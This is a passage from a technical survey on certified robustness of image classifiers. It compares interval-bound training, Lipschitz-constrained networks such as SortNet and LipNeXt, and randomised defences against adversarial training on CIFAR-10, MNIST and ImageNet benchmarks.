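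The student needs to train on attacked images to learn its teacher's robustness. In an experiment without the interval term, Melis and colleagues trained a student to match its teacher on clean CIFAR-10 images only. At 8/255, the teacher had 42.48% accuracy under attack and the student had 0.52%. When the student trained on attacked images, it reached 41.64%.

The weight on the interval term, α, matters just as much. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. Clean and attacked accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term was too weak to keep the network's robustness provable.

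### Certifying the trained network

After training with these mixed losses, a verifier is still needed to prove that the network is robust, usually by branch and bound. It computes bounds and, where they are too loose for a proof, splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each.

The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so it stays below 1.5 for x in [−1, 1], but interval bounds over the whole range can't prove this. They give [0, 1] for each term and therefore [0, 2] for the sum. Splitting the range at zero makes the proof work. If x is in [0, 1], the second term is 0 and the sum lies in [0, 1]. If x is in [−1, 0], the first term is 0 and the sum again lies in [0, 1].

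The verifier splits on unstable neurons. A ReLU neuron is unstable for a given image if some allowed changes to the image make the neuron's input negative and others make it positive. A stable neuron always outputs zero or always passes its input through, so it needs no splitting. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with many unstable neurons may exhaust the time limit, usually 1,000 seconds per image. Within each case, practical verifiers use tighter bounds than interval bounds.

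A certificate obtained in this way covers the full threat model, even if SABR training only ever used a small box inside it.

### One seven-layer network for every method

For CTBench, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with every method and tuned each method's settings. Earlier papers had often copied competing methods' published results, even though those came from different verifiers and time limits. The adversarial training methods were plain PGD training and EDAC, a newer form whose MNIST result was given earlier. They attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, and the certified networks with a similarly strong combination of PGD and the verifier's own search for harmful changes.

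| Data and radius | Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
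| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | about 0% |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP provides a guarantee, but its clean accuracy is about ten points lower than EDAC's. Its certified accuracy is also eight points below EDAC's attacked accuracy, so it fails the strict test. EDAC's network is probably more robust, since later attacks have rarely reduced the accuracy of plain adversarially trained networks by as much as eight points.

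At 8/255, the loss in clean accuracy grows to almost 25 points. MTL-IBP is closer to plain PGD training in robustness. Its certified accuracy is half a point below PGD's attacked accuracy, and its attacked accuracy is very slightly higher than PGD's. EDAC is still much more robust than MTL-IBP.

MNIST at radius 0.3 is the only setting in the table where a certified network passes the strict test. TAPS's certified accuracy is 0.12 percentage points above PGD's attacked accuracy, so the TAPS network is provably more robust than that PGD network. There is no such proof that it is more robust than the EDAC network. At radius 0.1, TAPS certifies 98.52% of digits and loses little clean accuracy, with 99.16% against 99.50% for an undefended network. EDAC's attacked accuracy at this radius is 98.95%, less than half a point above TAPS's certified accuracy.

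Switching between certified methods does not help much, because they fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six of them on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3. For 452 of the 10,000 digits, none of the six produced a network that was provably correct. If the methods failed independently, the expected number would be practically zero, so some digits seem to be hard for all six.

Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on the same library and network. Each row below compares a student's certified accuracy with its own teacher's accuracy under attack, as the strict test requires.

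| Data and radius | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | Attacked, teacher | Attacked, student | Certified, student | Certified student minus attacked teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% | −0.44 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | −7.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | −6.15 |
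| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | −4.97 |

Only the MNIST student at 0.3 passes. The CIFAR-10 student at 8/255 loses the most accuracy relative to its teacher, with clean accuracy almost 20 points lower and attacked accuracy five points lower. But its certified accuracy is slightly higher than that of any ReLU network in CTBench at that radius. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture instead of ReLU units, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy.

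### What widens the gap

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, investigated why certified training does worse. They compared adversarial training with four older certified methods and attacked all the networks with AutoAttack, so loose verification could not explain the results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy under attack was 62.2% for adversarial training and 57.3% for the best certified method.

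That certified method was COAP, which most of the experiments used. For an unstable neuron, COAP confines the output to the region between two parallel lines. For example, if the neuron's input can range from −1 to 3, COAP allows any output from 0 to 0.75 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. For a stable neuron, COAP is exact.

Experimenters cannot adjust how far apart the classes are in real images, so De Bartolomeis and colleagues also used artificial data. They drew points at random from two concentric spheres in ten dimensions and trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. The training set had 500 points, and the network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The difference between the spheres' radii is the margin, the shortest possible distance between points of different classes. With a margin of 20, a spherical boundary halfway between the classes would resist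 any l2 change smaller than 10. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists at the perturbation radii they tested, so a method's failure means that its training did not find one.

They varied three things:

- **Radius.** The larger the allowed change, the further COAP fell behind adversarial training, in both clean and attacked accuracy. The same happened on CIFAR-10 under l2 attacks. COAP's deficit in attacked accuracy was 1.6 points at a radius of 9/255, 7.0 at 18/255, 14.9 at 36/255 and 24.4 at 72/255.
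- **Shape of the threat model.** Here the attacker could move a point only along k random, mutually perpendicular lines, by a fixed maximum distance. More lines give the attacker a better chance of moving almost straight towards the other class. As k increased, the gap on the spheres grew to as much as 25 points of clean accuracy and 45 of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it reached 15 and 5 points. A search along each line finds the worst change exactly, so a weak attack cannot have flattered adversarial training.
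- **Class margin.** Moving the spheres closer together widened the gap to as much as 30 points of clean accuracy and 35 of robust accuracy.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues think unstable neurons connect these effects. A larger radius or a smaller margin requires a more intricate boundary, with more linear pieces, and leaves more training points close to it. More neurons then change state within the threat model. COAP's bounds become looser, and the region it has to classify correctly may extend past the true boundary. The number of unstable neurons during training did rise with all three factors. This is still a correlation, since nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else in the network fixed.

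The effect of radius holds only in part for interval methods. It is clear in clean accuracy, where MTL-IBP's deficit against EDAC grows from 10 to 25 points between 2/255 and 8/255. In attacked accuracy, the deficit grows only from 4.7 to 6.5 points, and against plain PGD training it disappears. De Bartolomeis and colleagues report a similar result in their appendix for Fast-IBP, an improved form of IBP. On CIFAR-10, it trailed adversarial training by 9.8 points of attacked accuracy at 2/255 but led by 2.3 at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.4, its attacked accuracy was 89.6%, against 67.9% for adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues point out that these runs used different training schedules and optimisers, so the exact sizes of the leads mean little, but a larger radius clearly does not always favour adversarial training.

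There is much less evidence on shape and margin. CTBench and AD-CERT cover only l-infinity attacks, partly because no deterministic certified training method for other norms scales well, according to Mao and colleagues. Whether SABR or MTL-IBP would do as badly as COAP on the concentric spheres seems to be an open question.

In newer work, Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in each network by feeding it 50 noisy copies of an image and counting the neurons that changed state. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many as one trained with EDAC. Certified training evidently reduces the number of unstable neurons, which makes verification easier but leaves the network less flexible.

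Mao and colleagues also measured the tightness of each network's intervals as the ratio of the best possible width to the IBP width. A ratio near 1 means that training has constrained the weights so strongly that the intervals are almost exact. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios close to 0, so the newer methods succeed there by constraining the weights less and relying more on the verifier. At large radii, reducing the constraint does not reliably help and can lower certified accuracy. Unlike adversarial training, certified training also fails to keep more neurons active on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, which may be one reason for its low clean accuracy.

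### Looser bounds that train better

Tighter bounds often make certified training worse, although they might be expected to help. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with each of five kinds of bound. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinarily trained network by how many digits it could certify as the radius grew, so a higher score means a tighter bound.

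| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to COAP) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but did worse. A strictly tighter bound certifies every image that the looser one does, so the best network for the looser bound would score at least as well under the tighter one. With a perfect training procedure, hBox would therefore have done at least as well as IBP, so its worse result must come from the search for good weights.

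Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles to training with tight bounds. Some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly, and some make the loss curve so sharply that training gets stuck. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) give an example of a jump in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. A network computes y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is a weight. As long as w is at most 1, the true minimum of y is 1. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines, depending on whether the ReLU's input range extends further above zero or below it. When w is 0 or slightly less, CROWN gives the correct lower bound, 1. When w is just above 0, it uses the other line, and the bound drops to w.

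Suppose w is 0.1 and the aim is to raise the lower bound. Following the gradient increases w, which improves the bound gradually. A small step the other way, past zero, would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1 at once, but the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. IBP gives a bound of exactly 1 on both sides of zero, so its loss has no jump there.

Balauca and colleagues smoothed the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. On a small network for MNIST at 0.1, training without smoothing gave 91.23% certified accuracy with IBP and 90.04% with DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same bound as CROWN. With smoothing, DeepPoly did better than IBP, at 91.53% against 87.02%. A version of the method that needs less computation worked on five-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a wide five-layer network trained with smoothed DeepPoly bounds reached 59.34% certified accuracy, three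 points more than the same network trained with MTL-IBP.

This supports the explanation, but it has not yet changed which method performs best overall. Tight bounds are too computationally demanding for the seven-layer network, on which MTL-IBP reaches 64.41%. At 8/255 on the small CIFAR-10 network, smoothed DeepPoly training reached 22.19%, while ordinary IBP reached 25.72%.

The paradox also has exceptions without smoothing. In De Bartolomeis and colleagues' comparison, COAP had the tightest bounds of the four certified methods and did best under l2 attacks and on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks at 2/255. This comparison measured accuracy under attack, while Jovanović and colleagues measured certified accuracy, so the findings do not directly conflict.

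### Tuning certified training for attacked accuracy

Researchers usually tune certified training to produce as many certificates as possible. An attacked accuracy obtained that way understates what the method could do if robustness under attack were the goal. De Palma and colleagues tuned for that goal instead. Their main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the two losses where MTL-IBP adds them:

$$L_{\text{Exp-IBP}}=L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

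De Palma and colleagues mainly wanted to make adversarial training faster. Training against a one-step attack takes much less time than training against PGD, but it can collapse. The network learns to resist that particular step, and its accuracy under longer attacks suddenly falls to almost zero. Networks trained against longer attacks also have a smaller interval loss, even though they aren't trained to reduce it. De Palma and colleagues therefore added an interval loss to one-step training, which prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10.

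The following results are averages over five runs with the seven-layer network and a long training schedule. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with 5 and 10 attack steps, and N-FGSM is the one-step attack used within Exp-IBP. The first five rows give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
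| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| IBP, certified | 29.02% | 21.62% | 16.56% | none higher than 3.67% |

Exp-IBP beats PGD-5 at every CIFAR-10 radius, and pure IBP beats PGD-10 at the two larger radii. IBP passes the strict test on average at 24/255, where its certified accuracy of 16.56% exceeds PGD-10's attacked accuracy of 15.14%. It also passes at 16/255, but by half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

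These wins have limited practical value. A classifier with 17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is of little use when guessing would give 10%. PGD-10 is also a weaker baseline than EDAC. On CIFAR-100, multi-step adversarial training remains clearly ahead, and the tuning lowers clean accuracy considerably. The experiment does, however, refute the common belief that interval training must reduce robustness under attack.

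### Comparing whole trade-offs

A certified training method has a setting, such as λ or τ, that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A paper that reports one setting per method may therefore compare methods at different trade-offs between the two. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings at which neither accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. They searched for these settings with 300 automated trials per method and benchmark, using bounds that are fast to compute during the search and a full verifier at the end.

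CTBench reports higher clean and certified accuracy for MTL-IBP (78.82% and 64.41%) than for SABR (77.86% and 63.61%) on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned the methods, SABR reached 81.96% and 64.11%, and MTL-IBP 79.87% and 64.54%. SABR now has the higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the higher certified accuracy, so the choice depends on which matters more to the user. Retuning also raised CROWN-IBP, an older method, from 67.60% and 57.11% to 76.33% and 60.94%, so much of its apparent inferiority came from poor tuning.

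Some claims of progress look weaker as a result. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has 30.67% certified accuracy, above AD-CERT's 28.19%, with almost the same clean accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, retuned IBP certifies 94.00% of digits, slightly more than either TAPS or AD-CERT and 0.17 percentage points above the accuracy of PGD training under attack in CTBench. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every method reaches about 35%, including plain IBP from 2018.

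Better tuning narrows the gap to adversarial training at 2/255 but does not close it. SABR's 81.96% clean accuracy is seven points below EDAC's, and the highest certified accuracy from the search is about eight points below EDAC's attacked accuracy.

Verification makes such comparisons time-consuming. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with the usual limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify and stop extending time limits to gain a few more certificates.

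They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, though they followed it themselves to keep their figures comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every method's front at 2/255 was strictly worse. Each certificate is still a valid proof for its own image, but the published percentages overstate the share of new images for which the same network could be certified.

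## Networks built with a bounded Lipschitz constant

One ordinary forward pass through a network with a known Lipschitz constant gives both a prediction and a radius within which that prediction cannot change, so the network does not need the separate verifier that interval-trained networks need to certify each image.

### From the Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never lie more than L times as far apart as its inputs:

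$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|\le L\,\|x'-x\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'$$

A function with L = 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, and it never increases a distance. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply. The first layer stretches a distance by at most L₁, the second stretches the result by at most L₂, and so on:

$$L_{\text{network}}\le L_1\times L_2\times\dots\times L_K$$

Ten layers with a constant of 2 could stretch a distance 1,024 times, while ten 1-Lipschitz layers cannot stretch it at all.

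Almost every ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the product of its layers' constants is usually far too large to give a useful certificate. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network gave the winning class for a CIFAR-10 image a lead of 10.2, yet a change of about 0.07 in the l2 norm was enough to erase it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. A large lead is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the constant is known.

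To derive the l2 certificate, suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz from the picture to the whole vector of class scores, and the winning class y leads its closest rival j by m. A change δ to the picture shifts the scores by some vector v, whose length is at most that of δ. The attacker does most damage by lowering the winner's score and raising the rival's by equal amounts, each at most ‖δ‖/√2. The lead therefore shrinks by no more than

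$$|v_y-v_j|\le\sqrt2\,\|v\|_2\le\sqrt2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

and the prediction is safe as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2}$$

A lead of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.35. The usual test radius for these certificates on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14, for which a lead of 0.2 is enough. This is a mild threat model, since a change of that size spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image moves each by less than one of the 256 levels. An l∞ change of 8/255 can be about twelve times as far from the original in l2 distance.

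For a network that is 1-Lipschitz under the l∞ norm, each score can change by at most the largest pixel change, so the safe radius is m/2, where m is the gap between the top two scores. The same constant can also limit how much a model's average loss changes under some distribution shifts.

### How the layers are made

Under the l2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any input. Dividing the matrix by that factor makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but it also shrinks its effect in every other direction. A matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.3 ends up with factors of 1 and 0.1. After ten such layers, a difference along the second direction is ten billion times smaller and hardly affects the scores.

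Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve every length, as a rotation does. One way to get them is to let training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the actual weights, since this exponential is always orthogonal. In two dimensions,

$$\theta-\theta^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-a\\a&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and its exponential is a rotation through the angle a. Training can choose any a, and the layer is still a rotation. Other methods use an optimiser that steps directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. A third approach adds a penalty to the loss that pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but it usually gets only close, so the exact bound is lost.

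The ReLU activation function never increases the distance between two inputs, but it erases differences between negative numbers. MaxMin, the common alternative, sorts its inputs in pairs, so (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). Reordering the numbers preserves the vector's length.

The absolute value function |x| shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. A first layer can turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|. If ReLU replaces MaxMin and both final weights are 1/√2, the output is only |x|/2. This halves the slope, and so halves the margin that a classifier could have built from this function.

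Limiting a network's slope does not by itself rule out any pattern of predictions, because dividing all the scores by a constant shrinks the top class's lead without changing which class is on top. However, a given kind of layer may not be able to produce every 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues report positive results for functions with a single output, including one for ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. The question is still open for the general case of several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

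### SortNet and the l∞ norm

Large l∞ certificates are harder to obtain. An attacker can change every input by ε at once, so a linear unit is 1-Lipschitz only if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. A unit that spreads its weight across many inputs can therefore respond only weakly to each one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) turned this into an impossibility proof in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. Their example classifies lists of d zeros and ones by whether they contain at least one 1. Any two different lists differ by 1 in at least one position, so a nearest-neighbour classifier can certify a radius of 1/2. Yet for some datasets of this kind, no network of such linear layers and ordinary activations, however large, can certify a radius above 1/(2d), which is 0.005 for lists of 100 entries. The same holds for every non-constant rule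 that depends only on how many entries are 1.

Taking the maximum avoids the problem. The maximum responds fully to a single input and is still 1-Lipschitz, because moving every input by at most ε moves the maximum by at most ε. Zhang and colleagues built the SortNet architecture on this idea. Each unit adds a bias to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The i-th largest value gets the weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. The weights add up to at most 1, so the unit is 1-Lipschitz.

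For the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 with ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the unit returns 0.6. Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow, so Zhang and colleagues drop each value with probability ρ and take the largest one left, which gives the same answer on average. The operation resembles dropout, and they suggest it may also reduce overfitting, but the certificate does not rely on that effect.

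The CIFAR-10 network has six fully connected layers, with 5,120 units in each hidden layer. Its clean accuracy is 54.84%. At 8/255, it has 41.50% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 40.39% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy on the test set is known to within 1.11 points. Certifying the whole test set took eight seconds.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison is their own AD-CERT student, whose certified accuracy of 35.84% is below SortNet's. AD-CERT does better than SortNet's best version on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (65.08% against 56.94%) and on Tiny ImageNet (28.19% against 18.18%). SortNet's lead at 8/255 is not mainly due to sorting, since a closely related network that uses only the largest value had already reached 40.06% there with a training method designed for it.

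SortNet passes the strict test against the small PGD-trained network in CTBench, whose attacked accuracy is 35.93%. The margin of 4.5 points is much larger than any that interval training achieved on CIFAR-10 at this radius, but that network is a weak baseline. SortNet fails the test against the small EDAC network, which has 42.48% attacked accuracy, and against Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher, which has 41.99%. A better proof could not change that, because SortNet's attacked accuracy is lower than either figure. SortNet would move ahead of EDAC only if a stronger attack lowered EDAC's accuracy by another 2.1 points.

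SortNet's certified accuracy is 33 points below the large Bartoldson network's attacked accuracy of 73.71%. EDAC and the Bartoldson network both use adversarial training, yet they differ by 31 points, so a larger network, more data and longer training, rather than the defence, could plausibly account for nearly all of SortNet's deficit. SortNet would not necessarily gain as much from the same resources.

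Size and data explain the loss of clean accuracy less well. SortNet's clean accuracy is 24 points below that of EDAC, which also lacked the 300 million generated images. SortNet is not small either, as its layer sizes imply about 120 million learned parameters. Its fully connected layers may put it at a disadvantage because they do not use information about which pixels are neighbours. Zhang and colleagues left a convolutional version to future work.

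### Larger networks under the l2 norm

Progress has been faster under the l2 norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the two leading approaches for that norm. The best recent deterministic results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its optimiser updates orthogonal matrices directly, in small rotations that take little computation. The network also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some of the features one position sideways, up or down. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that shifts, possibly with a change of sign, are the only convolutions that preserve all distances when each channel has its own filter and the image wraps around at its edges.

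The table gives CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt and for BRONet, the strongest earlier network overall, from 2025. The last three columns are certified accuracies.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
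| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At this small radius, a guarantee no longer reduces clean accuracy much. The largest LipNeXt network classifies 92.7% of clean images correctly, less than seven points below the best undefended classifier. Certified accuracy still falls by 26 points between radii of 36/255 and 108/255. These results don't allow a strict comparison with adversarial training, because researchers usually test it at an l2 radius of 0.5 and the table stops at 0.42.

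ImageNet remains much harder. With two billion parameters, LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. This is a large improvement over the earlier network in Hu and colleagues' comparison, which had 14.2% certified accuracy at the same radius, but both LipNeXt versions have much lower clean accuracy than the best undefended classifier, which reaches 91.0%.

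These certificates also depend on the software computing the constant correctly. The safe radius is the lead divided by a multiple of L, so a program that underestimates L overstates the radius. Power iteration, a common way to compute a matrix's largest stretching factor, approaches the true value from below, so it can underestimate L if it stops too early. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the older method GloRo, in which the reference program certified 98.42% of MNIST images at an l2 radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. They also point out that LipNeXt is trained with low-precision numbers, so the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

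### Adding randomness inside the network

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a defence meant to improve both l2 certificates and accuracy under l∞ attacks. HyCAS replaces each convolution with three parallel branches. The first filters out high frequencies before a rescaled convolution, the second uses only a rescaled convolution, and the third uses randomly drawn filters. Each branch multiplies its features by random factors between 1 and 2, and the network blends the three outputs. The network redraws the random filters and factors on every pass and adds Gaussian noise to the input, as in randomised smoothing.

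On CIFAR-10, HyCAS has 85.4% clean accuracy and a reported certified accuracy of 56.7% at an l2 radius of 0.5, against 51.4% for the best rival in the comparison. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at the same radius is 55.6% for HyCAS and 52.7% for the best rival. The largest certified gain is 7.3 points, on chest X-rays. Under l∞ attacks on medical images, the largest gain is 4.2 points (77.3% against 73.1%), also on chest X-rays, at a radius of 16/255.

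HyCAS's certificate covers only l2 changes. An l2 guarantee implies some l∞ protection, because an l2 ball of radius 1.74 contains every l∞ change of up to 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image. But HyCAS certifies at most 23.4% of these images at a radius of 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so the implied l∞ guarantee would be well below SortNet's 40.39%. The l∞ accuracies that Dhar and colleagues report are empirical.

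The l2 proof, as given, also does not support the certified radius claimed for a deep network. The random factors give each branch a Lipschitz constant of up to 2. Dhar and colleagues state that a network of many such blocks also has a constant of at most 2, and conclude that a lead of Δ certifies a radius of Δ/4. But the constants of successive blocks multiply, so ten blocks could reach 1,024. Dhar and colleagues also say that one type of block can double the constant of the whole network, which contradicts their bound of 2.

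The theorem behind randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant and could support many, but not all, of the reported figures. It gives a radius equal to the noise level σ times a number of standard deviations, which depends on the winning class's share of the vote. HyCAS reportedly certifies 8.52% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. That radius is eight standard deviations, so the winning class would have to lose fewer than one vote in a quadrillion, which no practical number of samples can establish. The certified gains should be treated as provisional until it is clear which argument supports each figure.

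The comparison also leaves out BRONet and LipNeXt, and their published figures cannot simply be added to it. LOT, an older Lipschitz network, has 64.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 in Dhar and colleagues' table but 49.5% at 72/255, or about 0.28, in Hu and colleagues'. The two groups evidently measured it differently.

The accuracies under attack should also be read with caution. The gain of 4.2 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviation over five runs (about 3.2 points for both methods), and most of the other gains on medical images are smaller than one standard deviation. Dhar and colleagues argue that the fresh randomness makes longer attacks less effective. Athalye and colleagues overcame that kind of protection in earlier defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, so the figures are convincing only if the attack did the same.

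### How much data robust learning needs

Training on generated images improved certified accuracy more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt did. For the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, the images added 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. Without them, making the network still larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because the network overfitted the small training set.

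Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of training set size by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, while more computation alone helped much less. The gains cannot continue at that rate, and they shrink on MNIST, where accuracy is already high.

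Adversarial training also depends on data and computation. The Bartoldson network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. According to Brau and colleagues, the scaling law fitted in that work gives a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%, and reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

On CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the data robustly and can generalise, but they struggle to do both at once. Lack of capacity does not seem to be the main limit. Prach and Lampert trained a network that had almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images, even at an l2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. They also built a single architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss.

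Prach and Lampert's "No Free Robustness" theorem shows how this can happen. For any number n of training examples, they construct a family of two-class problems with three properties:

1. Every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
2. A simple learning method always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
3. Every learning method, averaged over the family and over random training sets, has a robust accuracy below 51%.

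Each example in these problems has d features. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule φ assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier that reads the sign of the last feature has perfect clean accuracy, but an attacker can set that feature to zero with a change of size δ. A robust classifier has to use the large features, which a small change cannot flip, so it must compute φ.

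The rule φ can assign labels in any way, so knowing the labels of some combinations doesn't help predict the others. With 1,000 examples, the construction uses 17 features. The first 16 have 65,536 combinations, of which the training set covers at most 1.5%. No method can do better than chance on the rest, so robust accuracy is at most about 50.8%. Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

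The third property in the theorem limits true robust accuracy for every learning algorithm, so it applies equally to adversarial training and cannot explain why certified networks do worse. This limit is also a worst case, since real labels are not arbitrary. People recognise objects accurately despite small changes to a picture, so the features they use must be learnable from some realistic amount of experience.

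CIFAR-10 does share something with the construction. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. When they removed the 512 strongest, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly from what was left. They then added back the 16 strongest components, so that the data had very strong and very weak features and none in between. Ordinary training reached 86% clean accuracy on these images, and robust training reached 35% robust accuracy.

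## Adversarial patches and classifiers that mask the image

A patch attacker can change one small region of an image completely but must leave the rest alone, unlike the attackers considered so far, who could change every pixel but only slightly. Anyone can print a patch and stick it on a road sign, so this attack is more practical than a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

If r is a grid with zeros inside the patch and ones elsewhere, the attacked picture is

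$$x'=r\odot x+(1-r)\odot z$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and z can be any picture at all. The defender assumes a maximum patch size but does not know the position.

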